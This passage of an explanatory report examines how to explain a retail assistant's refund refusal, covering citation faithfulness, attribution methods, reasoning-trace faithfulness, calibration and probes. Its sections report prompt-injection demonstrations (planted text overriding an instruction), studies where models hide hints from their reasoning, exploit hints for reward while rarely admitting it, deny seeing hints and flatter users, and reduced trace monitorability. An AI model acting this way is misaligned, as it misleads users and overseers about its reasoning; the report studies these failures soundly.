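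For relevant documents that the first answer had not cited, this happened with 9% to 15% of cited sentences on three Wikipedia-based question sets, and with 3% on a set based on other web pages. These rates are far below 57%, but the models differ, and Wallat and colleagues counted only answers in which the planted phrase reappeared. The control is also a reason to doubt their 55%, because that version of the test uses documents that the answer already cites, and some of those citations would probably have been there without the planted phrase.

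Both studies show that citations can follow wording rather than meaning, but they give weaker evidence that the answers came from the model's memory. Khan and Bhuyan point out that the altered document contains the words of the claim, so a model told to answer only from the documents might cite it for that reason. They did not check by hand how often this happened.

They also tested three models that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model by rewarding correct answers. None cited more faithfully than the original, and one did slightly worse on one set of questions. The test would probably have detected a change of seven percentage points or more. This is unsurprising because the training gives a correct answer the full reward even when its citation is wrong.

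Van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, studied what makes Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct start a citation. They ran each question once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one, then copied internal values from one run into the other to see which of them had this effect. For the question "What is the capital of Uganda?", an important early step was matching the word "Uganda" in the document with the same word in the question. The values at the answer mattered less than the researchers had expected, which suggests that producing the answer and starting a citation are partly separate processes.

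The experiment covers one small model and simple factual questions. If larger models work similarly, a retailer has reason to be careful, because its policy pages share much of their vocabulary and matching words could easily lead to the wrong page.

### ContextCite

*ContextCite* ignores the model's own citations and estimates which parts of the supplied text caused a statement. It takes these steps:

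1. Split the text into sources, usually sentences.
2. Draw random subsets, keeping each source with a probability of one half.
3. For each subset, run the model and record p, the probability it gives to the original statement.
4. Convert each p to log-odds, log[p / (1 − p)], which have no upper or lower limit and so suit a linear fit better than probabilities do.
5. Fit a linear model that predicts the log-odds from the sources present, and use its weights as the scores.

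The fit is a version of LIME's regression that weights every subset equally and uses a penalty to set many scores to exactly zero. The penalty suits the task because a statement usually depends on only a few sources, and it reduces the number of runs needed. In one example about the weather in Antarctica, 32 runs were enough to identify the two sentences that mattered in a text of 98.

The researchers tested ContextCite on summaries and question answering with two small open-weight models. They removed the highest-scoring source sentences and measured how far the log-probability of the generated statement fell. With 32 runs per statement, ContextCite matched or beat scores based on attention, gradients, similarity of meaning and removing one sentence at a time. Attention-based scores came close for one model but did poorly for the other.

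The scores can also reveal tampering. When the researchers hid instructions in the text to control the answer, ContextCite ranked them as the most influential source more than 95% of the time. In another test, a model judged its own answers more accurately when given only the top-scoring sentences instead of the full text. A support worker might likewise benefit from reading the three sentences that caused a refusal and checking whether they justify it.

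Many companies that rent their model cannot use ContextCite, just as they cannot use MExGen's log-probability scores. ContextCite also keeps the earlier part of the answer in place when it scores a later statement. If the answer has already told the customer that a refund is impossible, the next sentence may depend more on those words than on any document, and the policy's score will then be too low.

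Newer methods need less computation. *AttriBoT* (2024) estimates the effect of removing each source by scoring groups of sources first and using a smaller model to discard unlikely ones. AT2, the method in *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025), learns from many examples how to combine a model's attention weights to predict the effect of removing a source, and it needs white-box access to the model.

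### When two passages state the same rule

Company documents repeat themselves. Suppose the search fetches both the returns policy and a help page that states the same 30-day limit. The numbers are easier to follow if they describe the chance of a refusal rather than the probability of one exact wording:

| Passages in the prompt | Chance of refusal | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Returns policy and help page | 95% | 2.94 |
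| Returns policy only | 95% | 2.94 |
| Help page only | 95% | 2.94 |
| Neither | 5% | −2.94 |

When two passages each give the assistant enough reason to refuse a request, removing either one alone doesn't change the answer, so a method that removes one passage at a time gives both a score of zero. An engineer might conclude that the refusal came from what the model learned in training, although the assistant would almost never refuse if both passages were removed.

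A linear fit to all four rows gives each passage a score of 2.94, before any penalty. Shapley values also divide the credit equally. ContextCite handles two copies well because about a quarter of its random subsets contain neither. But if five passages stated the limit, only one subset in 32 would leave them all out, on average. With 32 runs, there would be about a 36% chance that every subset included at least one of them, and the refusal would then seem to depend on none of them.

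An engineer can avoid this by grouping passages with the same content and removing each group in turn. The model's citation of the returns policy could still be faithful in this example. Wallat and colleagues accept that a model may use other evidence when a document changes, so an unchanged answer does not prove that the model did not use the document it cited.

### Explanations over sets of documents

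Other methods search for sets of documents that determine the answer, instead of scoring each document. They need only the text of the answers, so they also work on rented models.

Rorseth, Godfrey and colleagues (2024), in *RAGE Against the Machine*, built a tool that finds counterfactual explanations by removing documents. It tries single documents first, then pairs and larger sets, until the answer changes or it reaches a limit. If the search in the refund case had also fetched a delivery page, RAGE would find that removing any one page doesn't change the refusal, but removing both the policy and the help page reverses it. RAGE can also start with no documents and add them, which would show that the policy alone is enough to produce a refusal. An engineer correcting the 30-day limit would learn from the removal search that both pages need editing.

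RAGE can also change the order of the documents. In a demonstration, Llama 2 named Roger Federer as the best of three tennis players when a ranking of match wins came first in the prompt. When that ranking was moved to second, the answer became Novak Djokovic. Both answers might have carried sensible citations, but a reader could not have learned from them that the order mattered.

A long list of counterfactuals can be hard to use, so *RUBEN* (Rorseth, Godfrey and colleagues, 2026) summarises them as if-then rules. Each rule has the form "if the prompt contains all the documents in this set, the output meets this condition". The user defines the condition, for example that the message refuses a refund, and a short program or another language model checks it. A rule is valid only if it holds regardless of which other retrieved documents are in the prompt. It is minimal if no smaller set gives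 a valid rule.

In the refund case there are two minimal rules. The assistant refuses if the returns policy is present, and it refuses if the help page is present. The delivery page appears in neither rule. If the assistant refused even with no documents, the minimal rule would have no conditions, which would suggest that the refusal came from the standing instructions, the order record or the model's training.

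RUBEN starts with all the documents and works down to smaller sets. If a set fails, every smaller set within it must fail too, because a rule for the smaller set would also have to hold for the larger one. The search can therefore skip those sets:

| Documents kept | Does the assistant refuse? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All three | Yes | Continue |
| Any two | Yes, for all three pairs | Continue |
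| Returns policy only | Yes | Minimal rule |
| Help page only | Yes | Minimal rule |
| Delivery page only | No | No rule |
| None | Not tested | Skipped, because the delivery page alone failed |

Here the search avoids only one of the eight runs. It avoids more when few sets produce the output, as with a safety failure that depends on particular documents. In one of RUBEN's demonstrations, the assistant was told not to give out banks' contact details, and a user planted text in two search results to override that instruction. With a weaker model, RUBEN found one minimal rule, which contained both altered results. With stronger models it found no rules, so the planted text had not worked reliably.

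When many sets produce the output, RUBEN has to test nearly every combination, as computing exact Shapley values does. One unusual answer, produced by chance, can also make a valid rule look invalid. Both tools are demonstrations, and neither paper tests whether people understand the explanations.

These rules, like scores for the words of a prompt, cannot reveal a page that the search failed to fetch. An engineer who suspects that a page is missing can add it by hand and run the request again. If the system no longer refuses, the search was at fault.

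### Tracing an answer to training data

If the assistant states a 30-day limit that appears nowhere in its prompt, the source is probably in its training data. Influence functions estimate how much a training example contributed to an output. They use gradients to approximate how the output would change if the example had carried slightly more or less weight in training, because retraining the model without each example would take far too much computation. Even the approximation requires a lot of computation for a large model.

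OLMoTrace, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI, searches the training data of the institute's open models for long passages that match the answer word for word. It returns results within seconds, but a match does not prove that the passage caused the answer. A common phrase such as "within 30 days of purchase" could appear on thousands of shops' pages. The tool might also find no match for an answer that paraphrases its source.

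Influence functions need the model's weights and training data, and text matching needs the training data. A business that rents a model normally has neither. To check whether a 30-day limit came from material it supplied, the business can remove every document and instruction that mentions the limit and run the request several times. If the assistant still refuses at 30 days, it probably learned the limit in training, but this test won't identify the page it learned from.

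## Can a model's own explanation of its answer be believed?

The easiest way to explain the refused refund is to ask the assistant. A self-explanation requires no access to the model's internals and no extra software, and it usually reads well. How far it can be believed depends partly on when it was written and whether the model that gave the answer wrote it.

A reasoning trace is the text that a reasoning model writes before its final answer, so it can influence that answer. Many products instead display a summary of the trace, usually written by a second model. A rationale is an account that the model writes when someone asks for its reasons afterwards. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) calls this a "post-hoc explanation", meaning that the model justifies its answer without changing it. Neither a summary nor a rationale can have caused the answer, because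 the model had not seen either when it answered.

When a model explains an answer, it may no longer have the reasoning it generated before answering. In a multi-turn example in OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models*, the software keeps the messages for the next turn and discards the reasoning. A model then asked why it refused a request can only work from the conversation, as a support worker reading it for the first time would. Anthropic's *Thinking* describes an alternative in which the business sends back an encrypted copy of the reasoning with each new message and Anthropic's server restores it.

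### What the main providers show

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all withhold the raw reasoning traces of their commercial models. As of November 2026, Anthropic instead offers businesses a summary written by a different model from the one that answered. For its newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, it sends this summary only on request. Some of these models may also refuse a prompt that asks them to include their internal reasoning in the answer. OpenAI also provides summaries only to businesses that request them, and Google's *Gemini thinking* describes the same default. The OpenAI and Google guides date from mid-2026 and cover GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3, so later models may differ.

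People who use ChatGPT also see a summary. A retailer's customers see whatever the retailer passes on, which may be nothing.

A company that runs an open-weight model can read the whole trace. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* advises developers not to show the raw trace to end users, partly because it might reveal the developer's instructions. In the refund case, those instructions could be part of the reason for the answer. If the trace mentions the hidden rule about sale items but the summary leaves it out, the customer gets a tidier but less faithful explanation.

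### The hint experiment

Researchers usually test self-explanations by adding something to the prompt that could change the model's answer, then checking whether the explanation mentions it. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and a faithful explanation should mention it.

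Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced this test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), they added biasing features, such as an answer attributed to an authority figure or worked examples whose correct answers followed a positional pattern. These features changed the models' answers, but the step-by-step reasoning never mentioned them.

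Those models reasoned in writing because the prompt told them to. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran a similar test on two models trained to reason before answering. They added six types of hint to general-knowledge and graduate-level science questions. Young reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it had changed the answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Written reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so length and apparent thoroughness are poor guides to faithfulness.

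Young repeated the experiment with 12 open-weight models and 498 questions. The five types of hint that added text to the prompt changed an answer 10,276 times. Young classified the traces in two ways. One was a keyword search, with unclear cases passed to a panel of three AI judges. In the other, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the trace relied on the hint.

| Hint | Keywords, then judges | Claude Sonnet 4 |
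|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| Hidden data gives this as the answer | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 88.4% | 79.4% |

The gap for the professor hint suggests that a trace can mention the professor and still present the answer as the result of independent reasoning. Claude classified 69.7% of all the traces as faithful, with rates ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice its earlier result. Young attributes the difference partly to more explicit hints, and suggests that changes to the model and a looser definition of mentioning a hint may also have contributed.

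Some switches may have had nothing to do with the hint, because Young ran each version only once. A sixth hint, which only moved the wrong answer to the top of the list, produced 186 switches in 5,976 runs, while the earlier-conversation hint produced 650 in the same number. If about 186 of those 650 were due to chance, the 35.5% in the table is too low.

Customers normally see only the final answer, which omits the hint more often than the trace does. Young found, by a rough keyword count, that about 87.5% of traces mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6% of final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, OpenAI's open-weight model, the figures were 93% and zero. The prompt asked only for a choice of answer, so some answers may have been too short to include any reasons. Still, a company that reads the traces could find a cause that the answers don't disclose to its customers.

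### When the cause comes from a tool

In customer service, the facts that decide a case often reach the model through a search or a tool call. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested whether this affects how faithfully a model's reasoning trace explains its answer. They gave 15 open-weight models questions on which people disagree, such as whether a county should resettle refugees, along with text that revealed the user's leanings. The same text appeared either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call. AI judges then checked whether the answer followed the user's leanings and whether the trace recorded a decision to do so.

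Every model's traces recorded that decision less often when the text came from a tool. Among answers that followed the user's leanings, the gap ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. The traces also recorded the decision less often when the model had to infer the preference from raw emails or browsing history than when a summary stated it.

In the refund case, the purchase date and loyalty status both come from the order record, so a trace that doesn't mention loyalty is only weak evidence that loyalty had no effect. The model might report a returns policy more reliably than a user's politics, since it is supposed to cite the policy, but Gema and colleagues did not test this.

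Telling models to explain more carefully does not reliably fix this. When the researchers told the models to name the source of each relevant fact and say how it affected the answer, the gap in unreported influence between the two routes narrowed for seven models and widened for four. In four of the seven, it narrowed mostly because the models became worse at reporting influences from the user's message.

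### What is known about the newest models

The hint test can reveal an unfaithful explanation only if the model follows the hint. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, argue that the failures the test relies on disappear as models improve, which leaves researchers with less to measure. They quote Anthropic's admission, in its documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, that it had no viable dedicated test of whether the model's reasoning was faithful. A newer model that ignores a professor's wrong answer is harder to mislead, but its explanations may be no more faithful than an older model's.

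OpenAI measures a related property, monitorability, which is how well an observer can detect a model's behaviour by reading its trace. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the company's finding of a "substantial decrease" in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra compared with earlier models. A retailer that rents the model cannot check this itself, because it never receives the raw trace.

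### Why training does not ensure faithful explanations

Developers train reasoning models largely by rewarding correct final answers. If two reasoning traces both end in the right decision, they earn the same reward, even if one mentions every influence on the decision and the other gives only a respectable reason. Rewarding correct answers therefore doesn't particularly favour the more complete trace. A trace has to help the model reach the answer, but it can do that without recording everything that influenced the answer.

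Young reports that in the Anthropic study, training for correct answers made models' reasoning traces somewhat more faithful at first, but the improvement levelled off. When training taught models to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned doing so in fewer than 2% of cases.

Training on human ratings has a different weakness. Raters can judge whether a reply is clear, polite and consistent with the policy, but they usually can't see what caused it. If they prefer a short refusal that cites the 30-day rule, the model learns to write such refusals whatever the actual cause. Young also cites research in which five leading assistants shifted their answers towards whatever the user suggested. A customer who asks "Is this because I'm a new customer?" might therefore be told yes because they suggested it.

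A model can give a misleading explanation without trying to hide anything. Mayne and colleagues found that when models predicted people's income, misleading explanations were more common when a person's education or occupation changed, while changes to sex, race or age made little difference. They concluded that the models mostly had trouble describing how they used the most relevant facts, rather than trying to conceal social bias.

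### The case for believing the trace

The best argument for trusting traces applies to hard problems. A model does a limited amount of computation for each token, so if a problem needs many dependent steps, the model may have to write down intermediate results and use them later. The trace is then part of the computation, and changing a subtotal in it would probably change the answer.

A model will probably need to write out the sums to calculate a refund when a customer returns two of five items bought in a bundle with a discount code and a partly used gift card. It doesn't need to write anything to check whether 40 is more than 30, so when it refuses a refund on that basis, its written reasoning could have no effect on the answer. Young recounts that Lanham and colleagues tested how much Claude models' answers depend on their written reasoning by cutting the reasoning short or inserting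 mistakes. The effect on the answers varied considerably from task to task.

Even a trace that the model does use to compute its answer can be incomplete. It might include every sum but omit the instruction that led the model to exclude the discounted item. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects to the hint test, arguing that a trace can be faithful without mentioning the hint. That seems fair if a faithful trace only has to be accurate in what it includes. But an engineer looking for the cause of a refusal needs more than that, because the omitted part may be what needs fixing.

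A reasoning trace can be useful even if it is incomplete. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) argues that reading traces can detect misbehaviour far more effectively than looking at actions and outputs alone. Mayne and colleagues found that the explanations models give to users can also be useful. They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, by having other models predict each one's answers to slightly changed cases. Seeing the explanations corrected a net 11% to 37% of the wrong predictions. But roughly 5% to 15% of explanations were so misleading that all five predicting models got the changed case wrong.

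### Teaching models to explain themselves

*Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) describes a method that rewards reasoning traces that let a second model predict how the answer would change with the input. In one version, the researchers plant a hint, compare the answers with and without it, and have the model rewrite any trace that misreports the hint's influence. This training improved a score for detecting that influence by 35 points, but prediction accuracy on more general changes to the question rose by only 2 points. The gains did not carry over to hints that argued against an answer. A model trained this way can still rely on hints, but it is more likely to report them in its trace.

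Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, trained models on more varied examples. An AI investigator looked for odd behaviour in real conversations, edited the prompts and recorded which edits made the behaviour disappear. The models then learned to predict, with a yes or no, whether a given edit would change their behaviour. Their predictions improved on new kinds of conversation and on planted hints, roughly matching those of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger outside model that read the same transcripts.

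Training the same models to write explanations in their own words worked less well. The larger model's accuracy in attributing its answers to planted hints rose from 59% to 68%, but the smaller model did not improve. In other conversations, the trained explanations helped weak models predict behaviour but misled strong ones, because the explanations contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

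Researchers disagree about whether a model has information about itself that other models lack. Karvonen and colleagues trained two small models on data about themselves and about each other, and each predicted the other's behaviour as well as its own. Mayne and colleagues found that a model's own explanations were more informative than those written by other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. The two tests differ too much to settle the question, since the first used yes-or-no predictions after training and the second used ordinary explanations from larger models.

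*Introspective Coupling* (2026) adds some evidence for a link between explanation and behaviour. The researchers trained models on explanations of how an earlier version had behaved, while keeping their behaviour close to that version's. The models' explanations matched their current behaviour better than the behaviour they had learned to describe. *Self-CTRL* (2026) rewards agreement between a model's general description of what it does and its actions in separate conversations. A company might welcome closer agreement, but it can come from a more accurate description or from behaviour that has changed to fit the description. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) takes on the more ambitious task of teaching models to describe their internal workings.

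Changing the prompt is easier than training the model, but it can make explanations look better without making them more faithful. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, larger models were much better at finding edits that reversed their own labels. When the models first had to give the key reasons behind the label, their edits became smaller and closer to the evidence people had marked, but reversed the label less often.

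### Testing the 30-day explanation

The assistant's claim that it refused because the request came after the 30-day limit implies something about other cases. A purchase from 20 days ago should get a refund, and so should a 40-day-old one if the policy allowed 60 days. An engineer can run those cases and compare the results with what different causes would produce:

| Version of the case | Cause: the supplied policy | Cause: a 30-day limit learned in training | Causes: the policy and the hidden sale-item rule |
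|---|---|---|---|
| Original, bought 40 days ago | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| Bought 20 days ago | Refunds | Refunds | Refuses |
| Policy passage removed | Refunds or asks for the policy | Refuses | Refuses |
| Policy limit changed to 60 days | Refunds | Refuses | Refuses |

Changing the date tests whether the assistant relied on a time limit. To test whether that limit came from the retailer's document, it is better to change the limit there to 60 days than to remove the passage. A model might use the policy when it is present but fall back on a memorized 30-day limit when it is absent. Removing the passage would then leave the refusal unchanged, and the policy would look irrelevant even though the model had used it.

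If the assistant still refuses at 20 days, its explanation was incomplete at best. To check whether the sale-item rule is causing that refusal, the engineer has to remove the rule from the 20-day version. Removing it from the original case won't show this, because the 30-day limit is enough to cause a refusal on its own.

Each version needs repeated runs. Karvonen and colleagues ran each version 30 times to investigate why the model Gemma 3 misread a short piece of code. Gemma gave the wrong range for a function in 26 of 30 runs, but in only 1 of 30 after they renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". In their evaluation data, they counted an edit as having an effect if it changed the rate by at least 50 percentage points, and as having no effect if it changed the rate by 15 or less. Changes between 15 and 50 points are hard to interpret, including in the refund case.

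The new date has to appear everywhere, so if the customer's message says "I bought this last month", that has to change too. The runs should use a test copy of the refund tool, so that nobody receives money by accident. The engineer should count the decisions and ignore the stated reasons. A trace is still useful for deciding what to change. If it mentions the sale, for example, the sale-item rule is an obvious candidate. A full investigation by Karvonen and colleagues, with 5 to 15 such experiments, cost about $1 to $2, which is affordable for a disputed refund but not for every message.

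### False about the policy or false about the assistant

The explanation "I refused because your request came after the 30-day limit" contains a claim about the world, that the limit is 30 days and the request came later, and a claim about the system, that this is why the assistant refused.

If the limit is 60 days for loyalty members, the first claim is false, and a support worker can find that out from the policy page. The explanation may still be faithful, since the assistant may have refused because of that mistake. Such an explanation would help an engineer find the error.

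False claims about the system are harder to catch, as with the hidden sale-item rule. In one case from Mayne and colleagues, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, contrary to its stated principle. Checking the facts in the explanation would not have exposed this, because the numbers were equal both times. The researchers ran each version only once, so chance may have played a part.

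Some explanations make outright false claims about the system. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) cites cases in which reasoning models denied seeing any hint in a question and then gave the hinted answer. An assistant makes the same kind of error when it claims to have checked an order it never looked up, though in that case checking the tool log is enough to catch it.

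## What can confidence scores and the model's internal activity reveal?

A support worker who cannot trust the assistant's reasons may still want to know how likely the refusal is to be wrong. A company can calculate a score for that likelihood from the search, the model's text or the numbers inside the model. The score does not explain the refusal, but some methods also identify which part of an answer looks doubtful.

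### Search scores and token probabilities

In most RAG systems, the search program converts the question and each passage into lists of numbers and calculates how similar the lists are. This score, called retrieval similarity, measures how close the passage is to the question. "We accept returned coats for 30 days" and "We accept returned coats for 60 days" would get almost the same score for a question about a coat, although at most one of them is the current policy. The program also calculates the score before the model writes anything. If the assistant refuses a refund in nine runs of the same question and grants it in the tenth, the score is the same every time, so it can't show which answer is right.

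Xiong, He and colleagues (2025) point out in *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* that a model given a relevant passage in its prompt may still contradict it or add unsupported details. A low similarity score is more useful than a high one because it suggests that the search missed the right page or that no such page exists.

Token probabilities measure how strongly the model favoured the words it wrote. An average over the whole answer can hide a low probability on the one token that matters. Suppose every token in an 80-token refusal has a probability of 0.98, except the "30" in "30 days", which has 0.3. The average log-probability then corresponds to about 0.97 per token, hardly different from 0.98. It would be better to check the probability of "30" separately, although a low value could also mean that the model was choosing between "30" and "thirty".

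If a rented model does not return these probabilities, *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests scoring the answer with a separate open-weight model, though that model may assign a low probability to wording that the first model gave a high one.

### Stated confidence and calibration

A company can also ask the model how likely its answer is to be correct. This works with any model, but the number is useful only if it bears some relation to the truth. Confidence is calibrated when it matches the share of correct answers, so that answers given with 80% confidence are correct 80% of the time. Suppose an assistant answers 200 refund questions and people check every answer:

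| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 100 | 85 | 85% | 10 points too high |
| 80% | 60 | 48 | 80% | None |
| 50% | 40 | 24 | 60% | 10 points too low |

The expected calibration error averages the size of these gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each row:

0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 10 = 7 percentage points

The assistant's average confidence is 81.5%, and it is right 78.5% of the time. These averages are close because the gaps in the first and last rows partly cancel out, so comparing only the averages would make its confidence look more accurate than it is.

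An assistant that stated 78.5% confidence for every answer would have a calibration error of zero, but its scores would not help anyone decide which answers to check. Scores are useful for that when correct answers get higher scores than wrong ones. AUROC measures this as the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A constant score gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The assistant in the table has an AUROC of 0.63. If support workers checked its 40 least confident answers, they would catch 16 of the 43 errors, compared with about 9 if they checked 40 at random. They would miss the 15 errors that came with 95% confidence.

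*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from 2025 and earlier on six sets of questions. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were most overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. When guessing a person's age at death to within a year, they stated 34.2% confidence on average, while the true probability was 9.6%. This pattern is awkward for customer service, where unusual cases most need a warning.

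Newer models vary widely in how reliable their stated confidence is. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and calculated each model's Brier score, the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better, and guessing at random with 25% confidence scores 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103. Five models did worse than random guessing, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worst at 0.367.

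The Brier score depends on accuracy as well as calibration, so a model that answers more questions correctly has an advantage. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview answered 82.7% of the questions correctly, and would have scored 0.143 by stating 82.7% confidence every time. It scored 0.103, which is better, so its confidence helped separate right answers from wrong ones. Larger models had better scores than smaller ones from the same generation, so a retailer that switches to a cheaper model should measure calibration again.

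A model's stated confidence can be somewhat informative even on extremely hard problems. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra estimate its chances of resolving open conjectures in geometry before it tried 87 of them. The estimates had an AUROC of 0.714.

A refusal is harder to score than a multiple-choice answer because it contains several claims. The assistant might be right about the purchase date and wrong about the policy, and a single confidence score of 80% would not show which claim to check. Even a well-calibrated score does not guarantee that the person who sees it will respond sensibly.

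### Agreement among repeated answers

If a model gives a different answer each time, at least some of its answers must be wrong. Semantic entropy measures this disagreement while ignoring differences in wording. *HalluScan* (2026) describes a version in which the software asks the same question several times and puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other. It then calculates

H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ

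where pₖ is the share of answers in group k. If seven answers out of ten refuse a refund and three grant it, H is 0.61. It would be 0 if all ten agreed and 2.30 if all ten had different meanings.

The grouping rule can be too strict for refunds. "We cannot refund this order because it is more than 30 days old" implies "We cannot refund this order", but the reverse is not true, so the two refusals go in different groups. A company that cares mainly about the decision could group the answers with a classifier that detects refusals.

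Some versions weight each answer by its probability. The version in *OpenHalDet* (2026) counts answers equally when probabilities are missing, so it also works on rented models that don't provide them. The main cost is paying for the extra answers. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) gives 5 or 10 answers as the typical number needed to score one.

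Semantic entropy does not always detect errors well. In *BEACON* (2026), it had an AUROC of only 0.595, while a detector that combined it with 30 other signals reached 0.825 in its best run. Semantic entropy also misses any error that the model repeats consistently. If the retailer's policy page is out of date, all ten answers may state the same wrong limit, which would make the entropy zero.

### Activations and probes

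A language model processes text in layers. At each layer, it represents every token as a list of numbers, called activations, which the next layer uses as input. In Llama 3.1 8B, each list has 4,096 numbers. Activations can contain information that never appears in the model's answer.

A probe is a small classifier that looks for one property in these numbers. The simplest kind multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability:

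p = σ(w·h + b)

Here h is the list of activations, w and b are learned in training, and σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training requires labeled examples, such as tokens that belong to an invented name and tokens that do not.

In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to detect invented names, dates and citations as a model writes them. On long answers from Llama-3.3-70B, a simple probe had an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.71 for a version of semantic entropy. Adding small trainable adjustments to the model raised the probe's AUROC to 0.90.

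Claude 4 Sonnet produced the labels by searching the web to check each item. A person agreed with 84% of 50 sampled labels. When the researchers planted errors in Wikipedia passages, the labelling process caught 80.6% of them and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged items. A retailer would need different labels, because a web search cannot show whether a date matches an order record.

A probe shows that the activations contain information about a property, but not whether the model used that information to write its answer. A high score on "30 days" is therefore a reason to check the limit, but it does not explain where the limit came from.

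### Sparse autoencoders and RAGLens

Individual activations are hard to interpret because each one usually helps represent many unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that converts the activations into a much longer list of features, nearly all of which are zero for any given token. It is trained to reconstruct the original activations from these features. Many of the features respond to one recognisable idea, and researchers label them by reading the texts in which they are most active.

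RAGLens, which Xiong and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, uses such features to detect answers that contradict the supplied documents or go beyond them. The researchers call these answers unfaithful, which here describes the answer's relation to its documents rather than an explanation's relation to its cause. RAGLens works as follows:

1. Run the question, documents and answer through an open-weight model and convert the activations into features.
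2. Record the highest value each feature reaches anywhere in the answer.
3. Keep the 1,000 features that carry the most information about whether training answers were unsupported.
4. Learn a separate curve for each feature that converts its value into a contribution to the risk, then add up the contributions.

The researchers compared RAGLens with 20 other detectors on answers from two Llama 2 models, using two sets of answers that people had labelled, RAGTruth and Dolly. The table gives the AUROC for RAGLens and five of the others:

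| Detector | What it uses | RAGTruth, 7B model | Dolly, 7B model | RAGTruth, 13B model | Dolly, 13B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGLens | Sparse features | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| ReDeEP | Other internal values | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Semantic entropy probe | Activations | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| P(True) | The model's own verdict on the answer | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.64 |
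| RAGAS | A prompted AI judge | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Perplexity | Token probabilities | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.51 | 0.68 |

RAGLens had the highest AUROC in all four comparisons, though its lead over ReDeEP in the last one was small. The paper prints the same perplexity scores for both models, which looks like an error. RAGLens's balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to supported and unsupported answers, was between 76% and 83%, so it would misjudge roughly one answer in five.

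RAGLens also depends heavily on its training examples. With the 7B model, a detector trained on RAGTruth, which covers several tasks, scored 0.80 on a separate set of summaries, but one trained on those summaries scored 0.53 on RAGTruth, barely better than chance. A retailer would therefore have to test RAGLens on its own conversations and probably label some of them for training.

Xiong and colleagues found that the detector performed comparably with sparse features and with a large number of raw activations. When it could use only a few features or activations, it performed better with the features. People can also inspect the features.

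One feature in Llama 3.1 8B is active just before an unsupported number or time in an answer, such as a person's age that the documents don't mention. GPT-5 wrote this label after reading 24 examples. To test the label, the researchers had GPT-5 use it to predict how active the feature would be in 24 new cases. The predictions correlated with the real values at 0.67, so the label is informative but leaves more than half of the variation unexplained.

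This feature seems to act more like a warning against inventing numbers than a cause of it, although the model often invents them anyway. When the researchers set the feature to a high value, the model wrote "an unspecified age" instead of making one up. With the feature switched off, the model wrote 25. An engineer who suppressed the feature to prevent errors might therefore get more of them.

RAGLens can highlight the tokens that contributed most to its score. In the refund case, it might highlight "30" in an answer that gives a limit the documents don't contain. A support worker would know what to check, but the highlight wouldn't show whether the model learned the limit in training or misread another number in the prompt.

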